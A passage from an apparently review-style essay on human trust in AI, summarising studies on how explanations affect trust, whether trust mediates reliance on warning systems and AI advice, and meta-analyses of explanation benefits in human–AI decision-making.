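Each kind of flaw lowered trust, and the flaws that people noticed more often lowered it more. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, average trust was 1.99 if they reported an error and 3.12 if they did not, compared with 3.23 for sound reasoning. A flaw therefore seems to have done little harm to trust unless people noticed it, though some of the difference may arise because people who already distrust AI are quicker to report errors. People also tended to trust the system more when they agreed with its judgment (a correlation of 0.82), which suggests that the answer mattered a great deal as well as the reasoning.

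Other studies found that poor explanations make people more sceptical. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions about Eurovision songs, and fewer of them followed the AI. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to humans, regardless of how accurate it actually was. People were reacting to the content of the explanations, but they were still mistaken, because a system can be accurate for reasons that look strange to people.

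### When does the content make a difference?

An explanation's content affects trust most when people can compare it with something they already know or believe. The law students had firm views on race and gender, and Park and colleagues' participants could check an invented detail against the picture. Someone new to pension rules can't easily tell a useful explanation from an empty one. Missing information is especially hard to notice. People spotted a missing step much less often than a contradiction, and nothing in the misleading bail explanations pointed to the use of race.

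People also need a reason to examine an explanation closely. Learners who received the grade they expected reacted little to extra information, and participants in Sharma and colleagues' study distinguished false explanations from ordinary ones only when they had to compare them. People probably notice fewer flaws in everyday use than when Park and colleagues asked them directly whether the reasoning contained an error. A confident tone made participants less likely to report an error but did not change how much they trusted the system.

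Reading an explanation closely is not enough if it is unfaithful, because people will then base their trust on a false account of the system. One possible remedy is to let people ask their own questions. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six more law students a tool that could show how the bail classifier treated defendants of different races and genders. Only one of the six (17%) trusted the classifier. The group was very small, but this result is much closer to the 9.1% among students who saw the actual rules than to the 88% among those who saw the most misleading explanation.

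## Does trust determine what people then do?

Designers who try to raise trust with explanations usually hope that trust will change behaviour. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance most when a machine is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for people to understand completely. It is hard to check whether trust changes behaviour, because both often change for the same reason. People tend to follow a reliable warning system more often than an unreliable one, and they also report more trust in it. They may follow it because they trust it, or just because they have learned that its warnings are usually right.

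### How mediation works

Trust mediates the effect of reliability on behaviour if reliability changes trust and the change in trust then changes behaviour. Researchers usually test for this by fitting two equations to their data:

trust = constant + a × reliability

agreement = constant + c′ × reliability + b × trust

Here a is the effect of reliability on trust, and b is the effect of trust on agreement when reliability stays the same. The direct effect, c′, is the part of reliability's influence that does not go through trust. Putting the first equation into the second gives

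total effect = direct effect + (effect on trust × effect of trust on behaviour) = c′ + a × b

Suppose that a more reliable warning system raises people's trust by 10 points, and that each point of trust raises their rate of agreement with the system by 0.8 points. Suppose also that reliability has a direct effect on agreement, separate from trust, of 12 points. The total effect is 12 + (10 × 0.8) = 20 points, of which 8 come through trust. Researchers call this partial mediation. In full mediation, the direct effect is zero. If reliability does not affect trust, or trust does not affect behaviour, there is no mediation, because the effect through trust is zero.

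The difference matters to designers because, if the 0.8 in this invented example is a real effect, a reassuring message that raised trust by 10 points would raise agreement by 8 points, even if the system was no more reliable.

### A warning system in a flight simulator

Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, had 44 people fly a simulator while responding to a warning system. The system was either 90% or 60% reliable, and it was prone either to false alarms (warnings when nothing was wrong) or to misses (no warning of a real problem). Each person worked with both levels of reliability but only one type of error.

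Participants rated their trust halfway through the session, before the behaviour the ratings were meant to explain, because people who rate their trust at the end may base the rating on what they have just done. In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, Chancey (2013) notes that several recent studies that accounted for this order had failed to confirm that trust was a mediator.

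| Effect | Did trust mediate it? |
|---|---|
| Reliability on how often people agreed with the system | Partly |
| Reliability on reaction time | No |
| Type of error on how often people agreed with the system | No |
| Type of error on reaction time | No |

Chancey and colleagues concluded that researchers should be cautious about treating trust as the "prime mediator" between a system's errors and people's responses. They advised practitioners to measure other factors too, because these might predict behaviour better.

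*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) cites this experiment and two others as evidence that trust mediates the relationship between reliability and people's dependence on automation. It omits that the mediation in this experiment was only partial, and it leaves out three of the four results. However, the experiment had only 44 participants, a small sample for this kind of analysis, so it could have missed weaker mediation. It also didn't test explanations, so it cannot show whether trust gained through an explanation affects behaviour in the same way as trust gained through good performance.

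### Why mediation remains uncertain

In an experiment like this, the researchers control how reliable the system is, so they can be fairly confident that reliability caused the differences in trust and agreement. But they do not control how much each person trusts the system, so the evidence that trust affects behaviour is only a correlation between trust ratings and behaviour, which could have other causes.

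Something else may affect both trust and behavior. People who are inclined to trust technology may report more trust in a system and also accept more of its advice. Researchers can remove the influence of such stable traits by comparing how the same person responds to a good system and a bad one. This does not remove influences that change along with the system's reliability. For example, someone who notices that most warnings come true may report more trust and also respond to more warnings, but she might have responded to them however much she trusted the system.

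Behaviour can also affect trust. Patton describes Sheridan's 1989 suggestion that depending on a machine makes people trust it more, because they want to trust the things they depend on. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of driving automation, describes a feedback loop in which people's view of the automation's performance shapes their trust, which then shapes how they use it. Asking about trust halfway through a session prevents later behaviour from influencing the ratings, but habits formed in the first half could still influence both the ratings and what participants do next.

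If influences like these produced half of the 0.8 in the invented example, trust would account for only 4 of the 20 points. The equations would still give 8, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake.

A stronger test would change trust while leaving everything else the same, which is difficult. For example, an experimenter could tell half the participants that a respected company had built the warning system. Those participants would probably trust it more, but they might also take the company's name as evidence that the warnings were accurate, and follow them for that reason.

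### Alarms and silence

In 2016, Chancey returned to the question with a larger experiment that separated two ways of depending on a warning system. Alarm researchers use "compliance" to mean responding when an alarm sounds, and "reliance", in a narrow sense, to mean carrying on as normal when there is no alarm. One theory was that each behaviour reflects its own kind of trust, so false alarms would reduce people's trust in alarms and misses would reduce their trust in silence.

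In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016), 88 people did a flight task, half under high risk and half under low risk. More false alarms made people less likely to respond to alarms but did not affect how they behaved during silence. More misses affected their behaviour during silence but not their responses to alarms. Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on responses to alarms. A Bayesian analysis, which can measure the evidence that an effect is absent, favoured the conclusion that trust did not mediate the effect of misses on behaviour during silence. The researchers concluded that the two behaviours do not reflect two types of trust.

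Chancey's 2016 dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, proposes that trust affects behaviour only when people face an obvious choice and recognise a risk in not depending on the system. People face a choice when an alarm sounds, but during silence they can carry on without making one. Higher reliability generally raised trust, and in the group whose system was prone to misses, it also made people more willing to rely on silence. The analysis found no sign that either change led to the other.

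The results on risk are less clear. Participants rated their trust in the system based on how well it performed, how it worked and what its purpose was. In the high-risk group only, false alarms affected responses to alarms through beliefs about the system's purpose, and affected behaviour during silence through beliefs about how it worked. The second finding is odd, because false alarms had no overall effect on behaviour during silence. A direct effect in the opposite direction may have cancelled out the effect through beliefs, or the finding may be due to chance, since dividing 88 people by risk and type of error leaves only about 22 in each group. If risk does matter, though, experiments in which participants have little to lose may underestimate how much trust affects behaviour.

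Mediation results may also depend on which trust questionnaire a study uses. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compared a trust scale developed by Chancey and colleagues with the widely used one by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, and found that the two scales measure different things. Trust might therefore appear to be a mediator on one scale but not on the other.

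### How closely trust and use are related

Patton collected studies that measured both people's trust in automation and how often they used it or agreed with it. Across 14 articles, the average correlation was about 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in use. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest came from a group of six people. In a published review of this literature, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) also call the average correlation "quite low".

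Trust was somewhat more closely related to how much people monitored automation. In three studies that tracked eye movements, people who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. In a fourth study, where people had to click to reveal further information, those who trusted the automation more clicked more often.

These correlations show whether people who trust a machine more also use it more, but not whether a person uses it more when her own trust in it rises. People interpret rating scales differently, so one person's 5 may mean the same as another's 4. Random variation in both ratings and behaviour lowers the correlation between them. The true relationship is therefore probably stronger than 0.15, but researchers still cannot safely use one measure in place of the other.

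In experiments that varied a machine's reliability, Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised people's dependence on the automation. A designer who saw only the ratings might therefore overestimate how much people's behaviour would change.

Conversely, people can change how much they depend on a machine without a matching change in the trust they report. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had people identify colours with an automated aid. For one group, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task; for the other, it fell from 100% to 50%. People's dependence on the aid followed its reliability, but the two groups' trust ratings did not differ at any point, though the questionnaire may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference.

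Whether people use automation depends partly on their confidence in themselves. Patton ran three experiments in which people could choose whether to use automation, one on managing a warehouse and two on detecting hostile ships. Use was related to the difference between people's trust in the automation and their confidence in doing the task alone. In the third experiment, it also depended on how heavy their workload felt. Someone with only moderate trust in a machine may still use it a lot if she doubts her own ability or feels overworked.

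Convenience and social pressure can matter as well. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports on interviews with students, who also thought aloud while comparing answers from AI systems and human experts. The students said they had little trust in AI because of its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but consulted them less, partly because of social barriers to asking. Interviews cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that making a source more trustworthy will not necessarily lead people to use it.

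### Explanations, trust and loan decisions

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, studied explanations, trust and behaviour together. Their 306 online participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, participants gave a first answer, saw advice from an AI that was right in seven of the ten cases, then gave a final answer.

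One group saw only the advice. A second could also explore five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, including the importance of each fact and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. A third got the same explanations through a guided conversation with fixed options. A fourth could ask an assistant based on GPT-4 questions in their own words. The researchers added this group in a follow-up, so comparisons with it are less reliable.

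| | Advice only | Dashboard | Guided conversation | GPT-4 assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Final answers correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |

A fifth version, in which the guided conversation encouraged people to compare their own reasons with the AI's, gave similar results to the ordinary one. All the versions with explanations made people agree with the AI significantly more often, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

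Trust does not seem to explain much of this change. Participants with the dashboard or a guided conversation rated the AI as more understandable and predictable. But the groups did not differ significantly in how competent and reliable they thought the AI was, or in their overall trust in it. If explanations hardly changed trust, by the mediation equation they could not have changed behaviour much through trust. However, He and colleagues did not run a mediation analysis, and their study could have missed a small rise in trust.

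Explanations had little measurable effect on trust, but participants who trusted the AI more behaved differently. The following correlations appear to come from about 245 of the 306 participants, judging by the reported p-values.

| Behaviour | Correlation with overall trust |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with the advice | 0.25 |
| Switching to right advice | 0.15 |
| Keeping a right answer against wrong advice | −0.20 |
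| Being correct when the first answer differed from the advice | 0.03 |
| Being correct over all ten cases | 0.15 |

People with more trust were more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether right or wrong, but were no better at deciding whom to believe when they and the AI disagreed. Neither of the correlations of 0.15 met the stricter significance threshold that He and colleagues had set because they were testing several hypotheses. Ratings of the AI's competence and reliability followed a similar pattern, and their correlation of 0.18 with switching to right advice did meet that threshold. Accepting advice somewhat more often would have helped in this task, because someone who always followed the AI would have been right 70% of the time, while participants averaged 64.5%.

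The study also shows why it is hard to establish that trust causes behaviour. Participants rated their trust after making all their decisions, so their behaviour could have influenced the ratings. People's general propensity to trust automation also correlated strongly with their trust in this AI (0.77) and, more weakly, with how often they agreed with it (0.22). Trust and agreement had a correlation of 0.25, which falls to about 0.20 in a rough regression estimate, based on these three correlations, that holds propensity constant. Propensity alone therefore may not explain most of the link, but the margin of error is almost as large as the estimate. Other studies disagree about how much this trait matters. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which propensity did not predict reliance.

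In a study by He and colleagues, a measure of understanding was more closely related to good decisions than trust was. Participants named the three facts that had influenced them most, and the researchers compared these with the facts that mattered most to the AI. People whose choices were closer to the AI's were more accurate overall (0.33) and when they had initially disagreed with the AI (0.20). However, this measures how far people used the same facts as the AI, not whether they could predict its output. People who rely on the same facts as a fairly accurate system will probably do well even if they do not understand it.

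Trust and reliance were related in much the same way among dermatologists who used AI advice as among the loan study's online workers. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who trusted the AI more made more use of its correct advice and resisted its wrong advice less. Trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how strongly they relied on the AI, close to the 6% implied by the correlation of 0.25 among the online workers.

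Trust can also be related to behaviour even when a particular design does not change behaviour by changing trust. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm a conversational AI was and whether it tailored its answers to the user. In every version, 38% to 44% of participants went from approving of an expert's opinion to rejecting it after talking to the AI. People who thought the AI was more competent relied on it more (a standardised effect of 0.21, p = 0.04), but there was no evidence that warmth or tailoring affected reliance by changing trust.

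### Letting the machine act alone

In all these tasks, people could see the machine's advice before deciding what to do. When they delegate, they must decide whether to let the machine act before they know what it will do. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both kinds of decision in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. The systems used language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best available.

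Teams chose two AI teammates before each round. On some questions, an AI could answer by itself, and a wrong answer could lose points and shut its team out of the question. Teams could prevent this by muting the AI for the rest of the game. On other questions, the players agreed on their own answer, then saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation before giving a final one. Muting didn't affect these questions, so a team could stop an AI from answering alone without losing its suggestions.

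The researchers recorded 387 decisions about delegation. An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted it. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have with their AIs active throughout. But compared with an ideal strategy based on knowing all the questions and answers in advance, 73% of muting decisions came too late. Another 18% came too early, by about ten questions on average.

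These results fit the idea that people respond to a machine's record, but they do not show whether trust plays a part in that response. Gor and colleagues inferred trust from teams' actions rather than measuring it separately. A team might mute an AI because its members no longer trust it, or because they have counted its wrong answers and worked out what they would probably lose by listening to it.

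On the questions with suggestions, the players' own first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs' answers was better, and chose it, would have scored 77.6%. The teams therefore achieved complementarity, meaning they did better than either the players or the AIs alone. But every suggestion came with an explanation, so the study cannot show how much the explanations contributed.

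One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons players gave for revising an answer. The most common was agreement between the AIs (54.8%), followed by the players' own knowledge (35.0%). Players cited an explanation in only 4.4% of revisions, the AI's confidence in 2.2% and its reputation in 2.0%. Explanations may have influenced players who didn't mention them, since players tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations or closely matched the wording of the question. Coherent reasoning and a grasp of the question were better signs that an answer was right.

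## Do explanations improve decisions beyond the machine's answer alone?

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment in which some people saw an AI's answers without explanations. The quiz tournament had no such group. The researchers had also noticed a weakness in eight earlier studies, including those on hotel reviews, plates of food and apartment prices. The machine in each study was better at the task than the people it was helping, so those people would have done best by leaving the task to the machine.

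### An even match between people and machine

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks that people and the AI could do about equally well. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. In pilot studies, people working alone got 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the law questions right. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions right.

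Each condition had about 100 online workers, who found out after each answer whether it was correct. Some worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- an explanation of the AI's answer only
- explanations of its two most likely answers
- an "adaptive" version, which explained the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low

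For the reviews, LIME picked out the words that had influenced the AI most. No automatic method gave reasonable explanations for the law questions, so one of the researchers wrote short arguments based on a test-preparation book.

The table shows the share of correct answers. The group averages come from *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022).

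| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 82% | 87.5% | 58% |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People with the AI's answer and confidence | 89% | 90.5% | 69.5% |
| The same, with its answer explained | 88% | 92% | 68.5% |
| The same, with two answers explained | 87.5% | 91% | 68% |
| The same, with adaptive explanations | 88% | 92% | 70% |

People with AI help did better than both people alone and the AI alone on every task, a result called complementarity. But no kind of explanation significantly improved their performance compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence. Adaptive explanations in which a person had chosen the highlighted text were also tested on the reviews. More participants found these useful (53% against 38% for beer reviews), but participants were no more accurate with them.

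The small overall differences combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law questions, people who saw an explanation with the AI's answer accepted the answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. They were therefore more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of 1 percentage point in accuracy on those would cancel out a loss of about 5 points on the other 8.

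Book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer improved people's performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could already recognise its mistakes on this task, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on it less after seeing a few obvious ones.

The comparison was demanding because people can already tell from a low confidence figure that an answer may be wrong. Some participants accepted any answer above a confidence threshold they had chosen, such as 85%. The experiment shows that explanations added little to answers that came with a confidence figure, but they might add more to answers without one.

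*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that explanations written by a language model increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and did not improve average accuracy.

Groups of 100 people are too small to rule out a modest benefit. An experiment with two such groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. It would need almost 1,600 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.1. Few researchers can run experiments that large, so the best evidence on small effects comes from combining many studies.

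### The average gain

Haag combined 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people chose between categories, such as genuine or fake, and each person worked with only one kind of support. Haag left out simulation tests and studies that showed explanations only after the task.

| People with the machine's answer and an explanation, compared with | Participants | Average gain in standard deviations | 95% interval |
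|---|---|---|---|
| People without help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with the machine's answer only | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

With a gain of 0.52, a randomly chosen person who has the machine's answer and an explanation would outscore a randomly chosen person without help about 64% of the time. With a gain of 0.09, a person with explanations would outscore a person without them about 52.5% of the time. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is fairly typical in these experiments, a gain of 0.09 is about one more correct answer in 100. The 11-point gain from Lai and Tan's heatmap was therefore highly unusual.

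The two rows draw on partly different studies, so subtracting one from the other does not give the exact effect of the machine's answer. But the difference is so large that most of the benefit must come from the answer rather than the explanation.

Schemmer and colleagues had reached almost the same estimate four years earlier from nine articles. Compared with the machine's answer alone, explanations improved performance by 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Unlike Haag's, this result was not statistically significant, mainly because Haag had far more data. The two estimates are not independent because the meta-analyses share some experiments.

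Schemmer and colleagues also counted a confidence figure as a kind of explanation, while Haag counted an answer with a confidence figure as AI-only support. Confidence figures can be very useful, as they were for people working with Wang and colleagues' faulty robot, so including them in Haag's AI-only group may make explanations look less helpful. Haag acknowledges that mixing answers with and without confidence figures in that group could have affected the estimate.

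### Study quality and types of explanation

Haag also rated the risk that each study's methods had biased its results, and judged 17 studies to be low risk, 12 to raise some concerns and 4 to be high risk. Common problems were not reporting how people had been assigned to groups, excluding participants after assigning them, and not publishing an analysis plan in advance.

The average gain over AI-only support was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, which was not statistically significant, compared with 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell from 0.09 to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06). Haag concludes that the true benefit of explanations is probably smaller than 0.09.

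That seems likely, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Only four studies were in the high-risk group, and their tasks or explanations may also have differed. In the comparison with unaided people, the low-risk studies found larger gains than those with some concerns (0.62 against 0.37), though that could be due to chance. In the comparison with the machine's answer alone, the interval for the low-risk studies runs from −0.04 to 0.14. This is compatible with no benefit or with a gain of 0.09, but it makes a large average benefit very unlikely.

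The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.49). The average gain over AI-only support was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the gain for feature attribution was significantly different from zero. The intervals for the other two were wide (−0.14 to 0.27 for examples and −0.26 to 0.21 for counterfactuals), so one type could still be moderately better than another.

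Haag suggests that the best type of explanation depends on the task. The idea comes from cognitive fit theory, which holds that people solve problems better when information is presented in a form that suits the task. For example, a counterfactual explanation may suit someone who wants to get a loan next time but only add effort for someone who has to sort cases quickly. This is plausible, but Haag did not measure how well each explanation suited its task, so the meta-analysis doesn't test the theory.

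### Together or alone

Even if explanations help people use a machine's answer, the machine or the person might still decide better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers from 2020 to mid-2023.

On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, so the 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for the second comparison.

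Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence figures significantly changed how people and machines working together compared with the better of the two alone. According to Guo and colleagues, about half of the results came from systems with explanations, so there were plenty with and without them. This is still weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because Haag compared groups that did the same task with the same machine, while Vaccaro and colleagues compared results across experiments that also differed in many other ways.

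It mattered much more whether the person or the machine was better at the task. When people were better, they and the AI together did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and others, in which an AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks.

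| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment. A simpler reason may also be that the more a machine outperforms people, the fewer of its mistakes they can correct and the more often they are wrong when they overrule it.

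The participants in Bansal and colleagues' study were about as good as the machine, which helps to explain why the study found complementarity when most did not. They also found out whether each answer was right, and *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* links explanations to better results when people receive such feedback.

The average also depends on how the person and the AI divide the work. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. They found an average gain of 0.22 over the better of the person or the AI working alone, but with so few results the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

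### Explanations that people can correct

Most of the explanations in these studies were fixed, so someone who spotted an error in one could only accept or reject the machine's answer. A concept bottleneck model lets people correct the error and see whether the answer changes. It first detects "concepts", which are features that people have names for, such as a striped chest on a bird, then predicts the species from those concepts alone. If it misses the striped chest, the user can switch that concept on and the model will recalculate its prediction.

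The list of concepts faithfully explains the second step, because the prediction depends only on those concepts. It does not explain the first step, so a user can see that the model failed to detect a striped chest but not why it failed.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested these models in two online experiments. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the second, 342 people judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed, with concepts such as "white throat". Each person judged ten items and received no feedback. The model was right on eight of the ten.

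| What participants saw | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Item only | 76% | 73% |
| Item and the model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Item, label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Item, label and concepts they could correct | 83% | 83% |

People with concepts did not do significantly better overall than people who saw only the label in either experiment. For the sparrows, both groups with concepts did significantly better than people without help, while the label-only group did not. This does not show that the concepts helped, because the direct comparison between the groups with concepts and the label-only group found no significant difference. However, each group had fewer than 100 people, so the margin of error is roughly 4 points either way, and the experiments could have missed gains as large as those in the table.

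One result for the emails was encouraging. When the model's label was wrong, people who saw its concepts but could not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). Seeing the concepts seems to have helped people resist wrong advice, unlike the explanations of beer reviews and law questions. People who could correct the concepts showed no significant improvement of this kind.

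People who could correct the concepts mostly did so sensibly. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and only 5% of those it got right. For the emails, where it is harder to say whether a concept such as "problem alert" applies, the figures were 22% and 9%. But in each experiment, more than a third of the people who could correct the concepts never changed any.

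When Bogani and colleagues left these people out of the sparrow analysis, accuracy in the group that could correct the concepts rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% with the label alone (p = 0.049). They conclude that concept bottleneck models can improve decisions if the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use the model.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence allows. People who choose to correct a model are probably more careful than average, and the researchers had no way to remove equally careless people from the label-only group. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out the same kind of people made no difference for the emails. But the concepts there were more subjective, so being careful may have helped less. An experiment could settle the question by requiring a randomly chosen group to check every concept.

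### Differences hidden by the averages

An average gain of 0.09 could mean that explanations help a little in every task, or that they help in some and do harm in others. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. In Haag's larger collection, chance could explain about half of the variation between results, and five of the 68 comparisons accounted for most of the rest. Without those five, the average was 0.10 and the results were fairly consistent. This suggests that large effects in either direction are uncommon, although removing the most extreme results always makes the others look more alike.

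*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) concluded that explanations did not improve decisions overall, though results differed between its two tasks. Both tasks had 50 people in each group and used the same type of explanation, a rule describing when the AI's prediction would stay the same. When people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, they were right 70% of the time with the AI's prediction alone and 73% with the rule added. When they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, adding the rule lowered their accuracy from 64% to 60%. Some of this difference between the tasks may be due to chance.

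Explanations can also change which mistakes people make without changing how many. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment by Carton and others in which people judged whether online comments were toxic. Participants were right 52% to 53% of the time with or without explanations, but with explanations they tended to miss more toxic comments and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones. This difference matters to a website's operators if they consider one kind of mistake worse than the other.

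Even an excellent explanation can achieve little if the facts of a case barely help with the decision, so Guo and colleagues propose calculating how much those facts could help before running an experiment. Their example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while not ordering one always scores 0.5. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimated that an ideal decision-maker who considered each patient's data would score about 0.12 more than one who made the same choice for every patient, an improvement of roughly 25%.

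An explanation could therefore be useful in this task if it helped doctors interpret the data. The four types Guo and colleagues examined contained much less useful information by themselves, so doctors would still have to study the patient's data. The next step is to find out how much of the possible gain doctors already achieve without an explanation.

These averages are weak evidence about tasks other than classification. Haag left out tasks in which people estimate a quantity, such as the price of an apartment. About 85% of the results that Vaccaro and colleagues collected came from choices between fixed options, and about 10% came from creative tasks such as writing or making images. In the creative tasks, people working with AI outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.19 standard deviations. This gain was not significant by itself, but it differed significantly from the loss of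 0.27 in choices between fixed options. Vaccaro and colleagues did not report whether explanations matter more in creative work.

Haag's meta-analysis also measured only accuracy, but explanations can affect how long a decision takes. In Bansal and colleagues' study, about 30% of the participants who judged reviews and mentioned using the explanations said the highlighted words helped them read faster. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, persuasive explanations slowed decisions and made their timing less predictable, without improving accuracy.

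Many of the participants were online workers doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, but explanations have helped more in some experiments with professionals, including factory workers and radiologists.

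## Why do people accept wrong answers that come with explanations, and what helps?

People often accept more of a machine's advice, including more of its wrong advice, when it comes with an explanation. There are three main accounts of why this happens. People may treat an explanation as a sign that the machine is competent, without examining it closely. They may be able to check the answer but decide it isn't worth the effort. Or the explanation may give them no way to check the answer. These accounts are compatible, but they suggest different remedies.

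### Signs of competence

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people form a general rule about whether to follow the machine and rarely analyse each explanation. They also argue that the machine seems more competent when it gives explanations. Lai and Tan's finding fits this account, since a random heatmap made people accept more labels although it contained no information.

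Mishra and colleagues tested a different kind of reassuring cue. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars, whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the correct answers. The language model GPT-5.1 had assessed each price from the photographs alone, from the car's specifications alone, and from both together. All participants saw the combined assessment as advice, and half also saw the two separate assessments.

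The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time both when the separate assessments agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement therefore gave participants no reason to think the advice was right.

| Separate assessments | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, but hidden | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Agreed, and shown | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Disagreed, but hidden | 68.8% | 53.8% |
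| Disagreed, and shown | 69.4% | 53.3% |

People who could see that the assessments agreed accepted more advice, both right and wrong. Seeing a disagreement made almost no difference. Participants may have thought the two assessments were independent, although both came from the same model and could share its mistakes. They may also have gone along with a majority. The experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

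Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict. This would avoid the false reassurance, but their results give little reason to think it would help people catch errors, since participants ignored the conflicts they saw. They also suggest telling people what a conflict means for the system's reliability. They have not tested this, but it could help if the system makes more errors when its parts disagree.

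The experiment also varied whether the advice came with written explanations. The explanations raised accuracy from about 62.5% to 65.4% (p = 0.025, one-sided). People accepted 74.6% of the right advice with explanations and 69.9% without them. They also accepted more of the wrong advice, 62.3% compared with 60.0%, but that difference was not significant. The effects on right and wrong advice did not differ significantly from each other, so these results do not establish that explanations improved people's judgment. Discrimination, the signal detection measure of how well people told right advice from wrong, rose only from about 0.27 to 0.35. Most of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from people accepting more advice from a system that was better at the task than they were.

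Participants would have been right 75% of the time by always following the advice, but even the most accurate group reached only 66.9%. Over the whole experiment, participants rejected right advice about twice as often as wrong advice, so accepting more advice helped them here.

### The effort of checking

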